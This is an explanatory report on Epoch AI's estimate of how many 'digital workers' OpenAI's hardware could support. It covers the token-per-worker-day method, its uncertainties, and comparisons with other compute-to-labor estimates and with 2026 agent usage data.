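# Epoch AI's estimate of how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy

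## The question behind the estimate

A digital worker is a unit of AI labor equal to the output of one person's eight-hour working day, on tasks that AI can already do. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published on 3 October 2025, Denain, Ho and Sevilla estimated that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had the hardware to run about 7 million of them. They used GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, as their example. They gave the true figure a 90% chance of lying between 400,000 and around 300 million, a 750-fold range.

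They wrote for Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that collects data on AI and forecasts its effects. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, the organization began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who catalogued machine learning models. It now relies on donors and also takes commissions from companies and governments. The digital-worker piece appeared in *Gradient Updates*, Epoch AI's weekly newsletter, rather than as a formal report. The newsletter's posts are shorter and more opinionated, and they give their authors' views, not necessarily Epoch AI's. The authors call the calculation speculative and "back-of-the-envelope". The subtitle has "tens of millions" of digital workers, while the median in the text is 7 million. Both figures fall inside the interval, which is a good reason to quote the interval along with either.

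### Why count digital workers

An argument about economic growth motivates the estimate. Labor limits how fast an economy can grow, and the human population can't double in a year, but companies can double their stock of AI chips in about that time. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's spending on computing, which rose from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025, though it adds that this pace might slow. Worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been about 2.5 times that of a year earlier since 2024. If AI could do everything a human worker does, more chips would mean more workers. The workforce would then grow at the pace of chip production, many times faster than it does today, and the economy could grow many times faster too.

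Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give the same argument in the form economists use. In one of their models, output is

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where L is the number of workers, human or digital, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and A is the level of technology. Doubling K alone raises output by about 23%, and doubling it again brings another 23%, so an economy that can buy machines but not workers gets less and less for each extra machine. Doubling L and K together doubles output. Today a society can reinvest its income in K only. Once AI substitutes for people, it can reinvest in L as well, and labor becomes what Erdil and Besiroglu call "accumulable". Part of each year's output buys more workers and more machines, which make more output, with no shortage of people to slow the cycle down. They reserve the term explosive growth for a year in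 which real world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%.

The word "fully" in "fully substitute" matters a great deal. If AI could do nine tenths of the tasks in an economy but people still had to do the rest, the number of people would limit output, however many chips anyone bought. Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth is plausible but warn against high confidence in it.

Judging how near such growth might be requires knowing how many digital workers companies can deploy today, how far AI is from fully substituting for human workers, and how both are changing over time. Denain and colleagues try to answer only the first question and leave the other two for later work.

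Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) distinguishes two margins of automation. On the intensive margin, more digital workers become available for tasks that AI can already do. On the extensive margin, the share of tasks that AI can do goes up. In an economy with 100 kinds of task, of which AI can do ten, doubling the number of chips would double the digital labor available for those ten and add none for the other ninety. A better model might raise the ten to twenty on the same chips. The figure of 7 million covers only the intensive margin, so it would be just as large if the ten tasks were trivial.

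The margins do interact. A company can use a chip to train a better model or to run more copies of the one it has, so using more capacity on one margin leaves less for the other. Newly automated tasks may also need far more computation than the old ones, so the count of digital workers could fall even as AI becomes more useful. There is some direct evidence of how far AI still is from full substitution. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page lists a November 2026 test in which the organization gave its own real work tasks to six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. The test covers only one organization's kind of work, but people do that work at a computer, where one would expect AI to do best.

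### How the count works

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. Models that reason before they answer also generate tokens that the user never sees, so a short reply can take many more tokens than its length suggests. OpenAI counts and bills these hidden tokens as output.

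Tokens give Denain and colleagues a common unit for machines and people. Their method comes down to one division:

N = T / w

Here N is the number of digital workers, T is the number of tokens a company can generate in a day, and w is the number of tokens an AI needs to match one worker-day, meaning one person's eight-hour day. If a company can generate 1 billion tokens a day and a worker-day takes 1 million, the company has 1,000 digital workers. If a worker-day takes 4 million, the same hardware gives 250.

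The division gives an amount of output, not a number of programs running at the same time. Because chips can run around the clock, one AI session that matched a person's pace would do three eight-hour days of work in 24 hours and count as three digital workers. A session running at a tenth of that pace would count as 0.3 of one. The authors acknowledge in a note that they gloss over how fast the AI runs. That omission matters for a job with a deadline, since a thousand slow workers may not be able to replace one fast one.

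Hardware limits T. Inference, which means running a trained model to produce output, consists entirely of arithmetic. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or one multiplication. Chip makers rate their products in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A model is a very large set of numerical weights, or parameters, and many models use only some of them, the active parameters, for any given token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains that each active parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition per token. This gives the usual rule that generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. The rule leaves out the operations that relate each token to the text before it, which increase as the text gets longer.

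Companies own a mixture of chips, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips by comparing the maximum number of 8-bit operations they can perform per second. 8-bit is a low-precision number format common in inference. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The comparison uses the chips' published specifications, and Epoch warns that actual performance can differ.

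Utilization is the share of a chip's maximum arithmetic speed that it actually achieves. It can be low during inference because of the time spent moving data from memory. A model processes a user's whole prompt at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, but it then writes the answer one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch the weights from memory again at every step. In Epoch AI's example, a model has a trillion weights, each stored in half a byte, so each step moves 500 gigabytes. Operators serve many users in the same step so that they can all share one fetch of the weights. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, Epoch finds that adding users raises the output of a 72-chip rack until there are about 870 users. With fewer, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time.

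With C for the combined maximum speed of the chips in FLOP/s, u for utilization and P for the number of active parameters, the tokens a company can generate in a day are

T = 86,400 × C × u / (2 × P)

since a day has 86,400 seconds. Some invented numbers show the scale. Ten chips, each rated at 10^15 FLOP/s and running at 10% utilization, perform 10^15 FLOP/s between them. A model with 50 billion active parameters needs 100 billion FLOP per token. The ten chips then generate 10,000 tokens a second, or 864 million a day, and at 1 million tokens per worker-day they amount to 864 digital workers.

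Every quantity in this calculation multiplies or divides the result, so errors multiply too. Halving utilization or doubling model size halves the number of workers. If utilization, model size and tokens per worker-day were each wrong by a factor of three, all pushing the result in the same direction, the answer would be wrong by a factor of 27. Denain and colleagues had to estimate all three from outside OpenAI, which makes the 750-fold spread of their interval less surprising.

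### Capacity, use and jobs

The figure of 7 million is an estimate of how many digital workers OpenAI could run if it devoted all its hardware for running models to them. OpenAI was already using the same chips to serve ChatGPT's users, so deploying that many digital workers would have meant stopping other things. The calculation does not fully separate total capacity from existing use, because one of its two methods of estimating the token count starts from ChatGPT's message traffic.

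How much AI labor people actually use is a separate question, and some measurements of it were published in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the total time humans worked. Use is also very uneven. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June the heaviest 1% of daily users inside the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day by using many agents at once.

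OpenAI counts eight hours of running time as an agent-workday, however much the agent gets done, whereas Epoch's digital worker has to match what a person would have done. The difference may be large. On tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention.

Outside the AI companies, the evidence is thinner. Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, reports that OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users and 2.5 million business customers, but a weekly user may be someone who asks for one recipe a week. In a more relevant survey, on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, one in five of 1,106 employed American adults said that AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor. The survey result doesn't show how much work they have moved to AI. Capacity also doesn't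 create its own demand, and when Epoch AI's newsletter returned to the subject in October 2026, the headline was "Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming. Is there work for them?"

Above all, Denain and colleagues do not want readers to conclude that 7 million people are about to lose their jobs. They write that humans and AI systems have different skills, and that there are many tasks AI cannot do no matter how much inference computing it gets. A job usually consists of several tasks. If AI can do only seven of a job's ten tasks, a thousand digital workers can take over those seven for many employees without doing any one employee's whole job. There may also be less demand for those seven tasks than the hardware could meet.

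However, the number of jobs affected could exceed the number of digital workers. Epoch AI's piece considers a future in which the count stays at 7 million but AI becomes good enough to automate software engineering and other remote work. An hour of debugging by a human engineer might cost $50 to $100, while GPT-5 might cost $1 to $10 for the same task when it can do it. With such a large price difference, the authors think those digital workers could affect the jobs of tens of millions of people.

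## From chips and messages to 7 million workers

Denain and colleagues estimated how many tokens OpenAI could generate in a day, first from its number of chips and then from the number of ChatGPT messages. Their two results differ by roughly a factor of two. They also used two methods to estimate how many tokens make up a worker-day, and those results differ by about a factor of ten, which accounts for most of the uncertainty in the 7 million figure.

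### Tokens from chips

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing power at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 800,000 to 1.4 million, based on reports in The Information, a technology news site. About 44% of this, or about 480,000 H100-equivalents, went to running models (inference), and the rest went to training and experiments.

Later evidence supports the 1.1 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts from the electrical power that OpenAI said it used, which was 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. It converts power to chips using the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling, and estimates that OpenAI had 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. If the number grew at a steady percentage rate, OpenAI had about 1.2 million at the start of October 2025. A separate model based on OpenAI's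 cloud bills gives 506,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.64 million at the end of 2025, but also about 1.2 million in October. The power figures probably leave out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could raise the total by up to a quarter.

The 44% also looks reasonable. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, $1.8 billion went to inference, $3 billion to training and $1 billion to research computing, so inference took 31% of these costs. For 2025, Epoch AI describes the split between inference and R&D as roughly even. Raising the share from 44% to 50% would add only about 14% to the number of workers. Stopping all training and research to run models on every chip would have multiplied the number by 2.3.

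The next step is to estimate how many operations the chips can perform. In theory, an H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At that speed, 480,000 of them would perform about 8 × 10^25 operations in a day, but real chips achieve much less. Epoch AI assumed a utilization of 5% to 30%, based partly on its estimates for Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1, two models whose weights are public. It also assumed that older chips use an 8-bit number format, FP8, and that newer ones, such as Nvidia's GB200, use a 4-bit format, FP4, which lets them work faster.

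With 8-bit arithmetic throughout, the chips perform 4 × 10^24 FLOP a day at 5% utilization and 2.5 × 10^25 at 30%. The geometric mean of the two utilization rates is about 12%, which gives 10^25 FLOP a day, the figure used in Epoch AI's estimate.

OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5. Epoch AI assumed between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters, so at 2 FLOP per parameter each token takes 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP. Dividing 10^25 FLOP a day by these figures gives 100 trillion tokens a day for the smallest model and 17 trillion for the largest. Epoch AI gives the range as 10 to 100 trillion. A model in the middle, with about 120 billion active parameters, would generate around 40 trillion. If the chip count and utilization also vary over their full ranges, the extremes are about 5 trillion and 320 trillion.

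### Tokens from messages

The other route needs no guess about chips or model size. Epoch AI starts from 2.627 billion ChatGPT messages a day in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. That is growth of 5.8 times a year, and three more months at the same pace bring the total to about 4 billion a day in September. The authors then suppose that a message averages 4,000 tokens. They add a quarter for the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models:

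4 billion × 4,000 × 1.25 = 20 trillion tokens a day

Epoch AI cites no source for the 4,000 or for the quarter. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, 4,000 tokens is about 3,000 English words, which is a lot for the things people mostly ask ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations on the consumer product and found that practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80% of them, while computer programming had a fairly small share. The average could still be that high, because hidden reasoning tokens count too and a few very long responses can pull it up. If the true average were 1,000 tokens, the total would be 5 trillion a day.

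The allowance for the API could be wrong in the other direction. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that agents working on coding tasks used, on average, 1,200 times as many tokens as a coding-related chat of several rounds. At that ratio, a fairly small number of programmers using agents through the API could use more tokens than a very large number of people chatting.

The total based on messages should be lower than the one based on chips, because messages reflect use and chips reflect capacity, some of which a company needs to keep spare for busy hours. The message-based total is 20 trillion, about half of the 40 trillion calculated from the middle of the hardware inputs.

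Epoch AI combined the two routes in a statistical mixture. A computer draws each value from the range for one route or the other, so the result keeps the extremes of both. The median was about 19 trillion tokens a day. Since the median of a mixture always lies between the medians of its parts, at least one of the two distributions must have a median slightly below the round numbers in the article.

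Epoch AI checks the 19 trillion against Google, whose models reportedly handled 980 trillion tokens in July 2025. Epoch AI converts this to around 35 trillion a day, though over a 31-day month it comes to about 32 trillion. The main text describes these tokens as "generated" by Google's models, but a note describes them as "processed". A model processes everything in a prompt, including long documents, but may generate only a few lines in reply. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that input tokens account for most of the cost of coding agents. If Google's total includes input, its models may have generated far fewer than 32 trillion tokens a day. The comparison is still useful for ruling out a hundredfold error, but it can't confirm the 19 trillion.

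The same ambiguity affects the chip-based estimate, because reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. If a model reads nine tokens for every one it writes, only a tenth of the tokens the hardware can process are output. The estimate of digital workers is then ten times too high if a worker-day is measured in output tokens alone. In practice the correction would be smaller, because chips read prompts at higher utilization than they write answers and can reuse stored results for text they have already read.

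### How many tokens make a working day

To turn 19 trillion tokens into workers, the authors had to decide how many tokens one person's day is worth. Counting the words people speak or write would miss most of their thinking, so Epoch AI instead took a thinking speed of around 380 words a minute. Over eight hours that is 182,400 words. At three quarters of a word per token, it makes about 240,000 tokens, and

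19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million digital workers.

Epoch AI calls this result tempting but questions it because the method treats a token from GPT-5 as worth exactly as much as a token of human thought. A person who reads a confusing error message may see the cause at once, while a model may find it in one line or only after several paragraphs of reasoning. The method also assumes that people think steadily at full speed for eight hours, which is more than most people manage.

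Thinking speed is hard to measure because people seem to think in condensed flashes rather than complete sentences. The rate of 380 words a minute counts only those flashes. The same thoughts written as full sentences come to about 4,200 words a minute. At that rate, a worker-day would be 2.7 million tokens instead of 240,000, and OpenAI would have about 7 million digital workers instead of 80 million, an elevenfold difference. The 7 million figure matches the published median, but probably by coincidence, as Epoch AI does not mention the higher rate.

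The other conversion is based on finished work rather than thought. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, has measured how long skilled people take to do a set of mostly software tasks and whether AI models can do them. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of this work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so the same 19 trillion tokens would be enough for between 2.4 million and 24 million digital workers.

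This is closer to what an employer would care about, because the unit is a completed task. But the estimate multiplies the tokens for an hour by eight, which is right for eight separate one-hour jobs and may be wrong for one job that takes all day. A longer job gives an agent more material to keep rereading and more chances to take a wrong approach. Failed attempts also use tokens. If a model succeeded on half of its attempts, and failures used as many tokens as successes, each finished task would take twice the tokens of a single attempt. Someone would also have to check which attempts had succeeded.

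Software may also be an unusually good case for AI. METR (2026) warns that a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete about half the time, differs by orders of magnitude between domains. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and operating a computer. Time horizons don't measure token use, so a domain with short horizons might still contain some tasks that need few tokens. But the result makes it risky to apply a token count from debugging to office work in general.

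### Why combine the two conversions

Epoch AI combined the conversions because it did not know how many human tokens one GPT-5 token is worth and expects the answer to depend heavily on the task. It gives the example of translation, which GPT-5 does with far fewer tokens than you would predict from a person's thinking time.

Suppose a human translator gets through 3,000 words in a day, which is 240,000 tokens when measured by thinking speed. GPT-5 has to write only about 4,000 tokens for the same translation, plus any hidden reasoning. If it needs no hidden reasoning, one GPT-5 token is worth 60 human ones, and 19 trillion tokens a day would make nearly 5 billion digital translators. There isn't enough work for that many translators, so the number only shows how much the result depends on the choice of task. On METR's software tasks, a GPT-5 token is worth between a third and a thirtieth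 of a human one.

The number of tokens per worker-day therefore depends on the kind of work, and an average over all the work AI can do would require knowing how much of each kind there is. Epoch AI doesn't attempt that. It uses the thinking-speed figure and the METR figure as rough guides and spreads its uncertainty around them. This seems sensible given the missing information, but it means the median doesn't describe any particular job.

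### Working backwards from 7 million

Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 7 million workers gives about 2.7 million tokens per worker-day. This is eleven times the thinking-speed figure but close to the geometric midpoint of the METR range, which is about 2.5 million tokens and gives 7.5 million workers. The published median is therefore roughly what METR's tasks alone would give.

A median of 7 million is odd for a combined estimate, because the thinking-speed conversion gives 80 million workers and the middle of the METR range gives 7.5 million. Their geometric average, the square root of their product, is about 25 million, which would have fitted the "tens of millions" in the article's subtitle better. The median depends on the weight of each conversion and the shapes of the distributions around them, which the article gives only in its accompanying code. A reader with a pocket calculator can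 easily reproduce the 19 trillion to within a factor of two or so, but not the 7 million, because the same central inputs could support 25 million just as well.

The interval runs from 400,000 to 300 million workers. If the supply is fixed at 19 trillion tokens a day, the low end implies about 47 million tokens per worker-day, six times the top of the METR range. The high end implies about 63,000 tokens, a quarter of the thinking-speed figure. Both are outside the ranges quoted for a worker-day, so some of the interval's width must come from the token supply or from values the text doesn't mention.

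With the worst quoted value for every input, the fewest chips, the lowest utilization and the largest model give about 5 trillion tokens a day. At 8 million tokens per worker-day, that is about 630,000 workers, still more than the 400,000 at the bottom of the published interval. The best values give 1.3 billion workers, more than four times the top of the interval. The distributions behind the estimate therefore extend beyond the ranges in the text on the pessimistic side, through either a smaller supply of tokens or more tokens per worker-day. Either would lower the number of workers, and 7 million is likewise lower than 25 million.

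### Which input matters most

Some of the inputs hardly affect the result.

| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's H100-equivalents | 800,000 | 1.4 million | 1.75 |
| Utilization | 5% | 30% | 6 |
| GPT-5's active parameters | 50 billion | 300 billion | 6 |
| Tokens per worker-day | 240,000 | 8 million | 33 |

Multiplying the last column together gives a spread of about 2,100-fold, but that would require every error to push in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel. Treating each range as a 90% interval on a ratio scale, the spread R of the result follows from

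(ln R)² = (ln 1.75)² + (ln 6)² + (ln 6)² + (ln 33)²

which gives an R of about 80. Tokens per worker-day contribute about two thirds of the right-hand side. Utilization and model size contribute about a sixth each, and the chip count contributes almost nothing.

The published interval is 750-fold, much wider than 80-fold. If the hardware inputs are as uncertain as the table shows, tokens per worker-day would have to span a factor of more than 400 to account for the difference. This reconstruction is rough, since the real distributions are mixtures and may have quite different shapes, but it is hard to see how another input could dominate the uncertainty. Someone who trusts the message count can ignore chips, utilization and model size, but still needs to know how many tokens a day of work takes.

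If OpenAI had published GPT-5's exact size, the 80-fold spread would have shrunk only to about 50-fold. Knowing the exact number of tokens per worker-day would have shrunk it to about 13-fold. Limiting the estimate to software work like METR's, where a worker-day takes between 800,000 and 8 million tokens, narrows the spread to about 30-fold, around 7.5 million workers.

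## Other ways to count and what later data show

Writers on AI have also converted hardware into workers by comparing it with human brains, counting copies of a model, and adding up running hours. Each method implies some number of tokens per worker-day, so the methods can be compared on the same hardware by keeping OpenAI's output at the 19 trillion tokens a day that Denain and colleagues estimated and changing only the definition of a worker.

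### Brains

Some earlier work divided a stock of computing power by the computing power of a human brain. Denain and colleagues do this for comparison. They assume that a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, which is 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, and that OpenAI's chips perform 10^25:

10^25 ÷ (8.6 × 10^19) ≈ 116,000

Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 workers and calls it around 500 times smaller than its own estimate. But its estimate of 7 million is about 70 times 100,000, and a factor of 500 would require 50 million. The article doesn't explain this mismatch, or the one between 7 million and the "tens of millions" in its subtitle.

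The calculation also assumes that each brain runs 24 hours a day, while a digital worker works eight. If each brain also ran for eight hours, the same chips would amount to about 350,000 workers, one-twentieth of 7 million.

Most of the remaining difference comes from assuming that an AI needs as much arithmetic as a brain to do the same work. With 10^15 FLOP/s, GPT-5 could write between 1,700 and 10,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI puts human thought at 380 words a minute, or about eight tokens a second. The brain method in effect requires about 55 million tokens for a day's work, compared with 800,000 to 8 million on METR's software tasks. For work that GPT-5 can already do, METR's measurements are better evidence than a comparison with the brain.

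Epoch AI also points out that the brain's computing power is hard to estimate. The eight-hour count would be 3.5 million workers at 10^14 FLOP/s and 35 million at 10^13, so the method can give a result above or below 7 million depending on the value used.

### Copies and chip-hours

*Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, opens with two predictions of how many copies of a model could run at once. In one, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. The other is that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4, assuming each writes 10 words a second.

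A forecaster can estimate how many copies of a future model could run by assuming they would use the computers that trained it. This assumption may be a poor guide to what a company would do. The company could rent more chips if the copies earned money, and it would have fewer to spare if it still had research to do.

Converting a number of copies into a number of workers also requires knowing how fast the copies run. A copy that writes 10 words a second all day produces 864,000 words, nearly five workdays of human thought at 380 words a minute. At that rate, 300,000 copies equal 1.4 million workers, but they equal only about 130,000 if a worker-day takes 2.7 million tokens, the figure implied by Epoch AI's median.

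AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, forecasts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to deploy about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second. Running them would take 6% of the company's computing power, assuming large gains in algorithmic efficiency and mostly specialized inference chips. If they ran all day, the copies would write about 58 trillion tokens a day, three times the 19 trillion that Denain and colleagues estimated for OpenAI. That equals 150 million eight-hour days of thought by AI 2027's measure of human speed, but 21 million digital workers at 2.7 million tokens each. However, a token from a superintelligent AI might be worth far more than one from GPT-5.

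caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, measures labor in chip time. Combining benchmark results with the prices of tokens and chips, the post estimates that half an hour on an H100 matches an hour of expert human labor, on tasks that models already solve. A worker-day then takes four H100-hours. OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference supply 11.5 million H100-hours a day, enough for 2.9 million workers. This falls inside the range from METR's tasks, though it is hardly independent evidence, because it too relies on how models perform on software and AI research tasks.

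01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal website, counts 6.8 million AI workers. This is close to Epoch AI's 7 million only by coincidence, since it covers the whole world rather than OpenAI alone. One of its three methods estimates how many AI workers the industry's revenue of about $90 billion a year could pay for, which depends on what customers buy rather than on what the chips could do. Its unit is more comparable to Epoch AI's. Each worker produces 57.6 million output tokens in a 160-hour month, or 2.9 million in an eight-hour day. That is 100 tokens a second without a break, so the unit reflects a machine's running speed rather than a measured amount of work.

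### The October 2026 count of agents

A year after the digital-worker piece, Epoch AI published a much larger estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026). Li and Bye start from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to AI chips, because a shortage of it limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 the industry could build with the HBM shipped from 2025 through 2027, then multiply by the number of agents one chip can run at once. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and OpenAI Codex.

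Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives a range of about 30 to 170 million concurrent agents using frontier models. Claude Fable 5 is at the bottom of that range, at 30 to 60 million. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model with public weights, so the choice of model alone can change the estimate more than thirtyfold.

Li and Bye then convert agents into full-time schedules. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works 40 of them, so an agent that never stops covers 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 schedules:

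33 million × 4.2 ≈ 140 million

170 million × 4.2 ≈ 710 million

1.9 billion × 4.2 ≈ 8 billion

They give the frontier range as 140 to 700 million, which implies that the "about 30 million" was nearer 33 million before rounding. For scale, they put the number of US knowledge workers at 100 million.

The estimates of 7 million and 700 million cover different amounts of hardware, so the gap between them does not represent a year's growth. Denain and colleagues count what one company could run on the chips it had in 2025. Li and Bye count what the whole world could run on three years of chip shipments, some of which had not yet happened, and they warn that slow data center construction could delay the hardware's use. They also assign every chip to agents. In a separate calculation of possible revenue, they assume that 20% of the computing power serves paying customers. At that share, the range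 would be 28 to 140 million schedules.

Even with the same chips, the two counts would differ because Li and Bye count hours and Denain and colleagues count work. An agent that writes 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI treats as roughly the slowest speed users find acceptable, writes about 3 million tokens in 24 hours. At 2.7 million tokens per worker-day, that is 1.1 digital workers, although the agent fills 4.2 full-time schedules. At that rate, 30 to 170 million agents would equal about 34 to 190 million digital workers. An agent that spends much of its time waiting for programs to run would write less, and a better model might need fewer tokens for the same job.

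The table applies the different units to the same 19 trillion tokens a day.

| What counts as a worker's eight-hour day | Tokens | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thought at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Human thought at AI 2027's 600 words a minute | 384,000 | 50 million |
| One agent writing 35 tokens a second | 1 million | 19 million |
| The median of Denain and colleagues | 2.7 million | 7 million |
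| 01.me's AI worker | 2.9 million | 6.6 million |
| Four H100-hours, from caseymilkweed | 6.6 million | 2.9 million |
| A brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s | 55 million | 350,000 |

The estimates differ by a factor of up to about 230, even though they all assume the same hardware. Those based on METR's tasks and on chip-hours, whose units are closest to completed work, range from a few million to a few tens of millions of digital workers.

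### Does the word "worker" mislead?

With a spread like that, it is fair to object to using workers as a unit at all. Many people see only the headline, and one about millions of digital workers sounds like a prediction about millions of jobs. One reader commented under Li and Bye's article that it was "almost like a doomsday prediction for millions of workers around the world". Li and Bye make no such prediction. They compare working hours, note that the quality of agents' work varies and leave open whether there will be enough demand for the agents.

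Denain and colleagues did more than most to prevent this misreading, and even their subtitle limits the claim to "a narrow set of tasks". But people can easily repeat the number without the subtitle, and the detail they are most likely to leave out is that it covers only tasks AI can already do. The objection seems right about the label but much weaker as a criticism of the calculation. Reporting only tokens per day would avoid the problem, but few readers would know whether 19 trillion was a lot.

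### What agents used in 2026

By 2026, companies were using agents heavily enough to give some evidence on tokens per worker-day, but the token counts first need to be split into new and cached tokens. At each step of a task, an agent sends the model the session so far, including instructions, files and earlier output. The model has already processed nearly all of this, so operators store the intermediate results in memory, called a KV cache, and reuse them. Reading a token from the cache takes far less arithmetic than processing a new one.

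In *AgentX*, a benchmark of long coding sessions from the research firm SemiAnalysis, more than 95% of input came from the cache (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that the median request had 88,000 input tokens and that one request in a hundred had more than 675,000. If the model writes 1,000 tokens in reply to a median request, the total is 89,000 tokens. At a 95% cache rate, that is 83,600 tokens of cached input, 4,400 of new input and 1,000 of output.

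The number of digital workers depends greatly on whether the tokens that models read are counted along with those they write. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 23.5 million per employee per day. It assumes that the models read 25 tokens for each one they wrote, which leaves roughly 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens a day by the per-employee total gives 800,000 digital workers, while dividing by output alone gives about 20 million. The second calculation is correct if the 19 trillion are all generated tokens, as Denain and colleagues describe them.

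Epoch AI also cites reports that some of Apple's software engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens. At Claude Opus 4.7's prices, that buys about 5 million output tokens plus the accompanying input. With Kimi K2.6, a cheaper open-weight Chinese model, it buys about 25 million. The $300 is a spending limit, so actual use could be much lower.

Meta's 1 million and the 5 million for Opus lie on either side of the 2.7 million implied by Epoch AI's median. That is mildly reassuring, but the number of tokens an employee uses is different from the number needed to do that employee's work. If Meta's agents did a third of a day's work with 1 million output tokens, a worker-day would take 3 million, but if they did three days' work, it would take about 330,000. Token totals don't measure how much useful work the agents did, so they can't show which figure is closer.

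### Why FLOP is a poor guide to long tasks

Long sessions cause another problem for the original method, which starts from how much arithmetic chips can do. A chip also has to fetch the model's weights and the session's KV cache for each token it writes. Unlike the weights, the cache can't be shared between users, and it grows with the length of the session.

In Epoch AI's model of Kimi K2.6, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. The cache takes up about 0.28 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens and would take up about 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000. With around 110 sessions of that length on a machine, the chips would have to move as much data for the caches as for the weights, and every further session would add more. The arithmetic units may then be idle while they wait for data.

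Chip specifications show how counting by FLOP can mislead. A rack of 72 GB300 chips can do 50% more 4-bit arithmetic than a rack of 72 GB200s, so a FLOP-based estimate would give it 50% more workers. But both racks move data from memory at the same 576 terabytes a second. When memory speed is the limit, the extra arithmetic doesn't help, though the GB300's larger memory can still hold more sessions. SemiAnalysis found a benefit of this kind when it compared Nvidia's B300 and B200 chips on agent sessions. The B300, which has 50% more high-bandwidth memory, got through somewhat more work.

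Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate running Kimi K2.6, a model about as capable as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. These chips made up about 40% of global AI computing power at the end of 2025. They could generate 20 billion tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion for requests with 25,000, and 500 million for requests with 128,000. At 2.7 million tokens per worker-day, that would be enough for 640 million digital workers on the shortest requests and 16 million on the longest.

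Some of this fortyfold drop may not apply to real agents. Epoch AI treats each request as a single exchange, so the model processes all 128,000 input tokens from scratch. With 95% of the input cached, the model skips most of that computation, and memory limits matter more. The figure for long agent sessions could therefore be well above 16 million.

Denain and colleagues write in a note that long tasks would appear in their calculation as lower utilization, and that a more sophisticated version could count memory bandwidth directly, as the AI 2027 forecasters tried to do.

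### How fast capacity is growing

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to generate tokens, for a model of fixed size and requests of fixed length, was growing about 3.4 times a year. Arithmetic capacity was growing at the same rate, and memory bandwidth was growing 4.1 times a year. Later that year, Epoch AI adopted a new index based on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026). Using this index, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) found that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6 times, while 8-bit computing power had grown only 2.6 times. A count in H100-equivalents, which reflect only 8-bit speed, would miss a good part of this growth. If both rates held for two years, the count would be too low by a factor of three.

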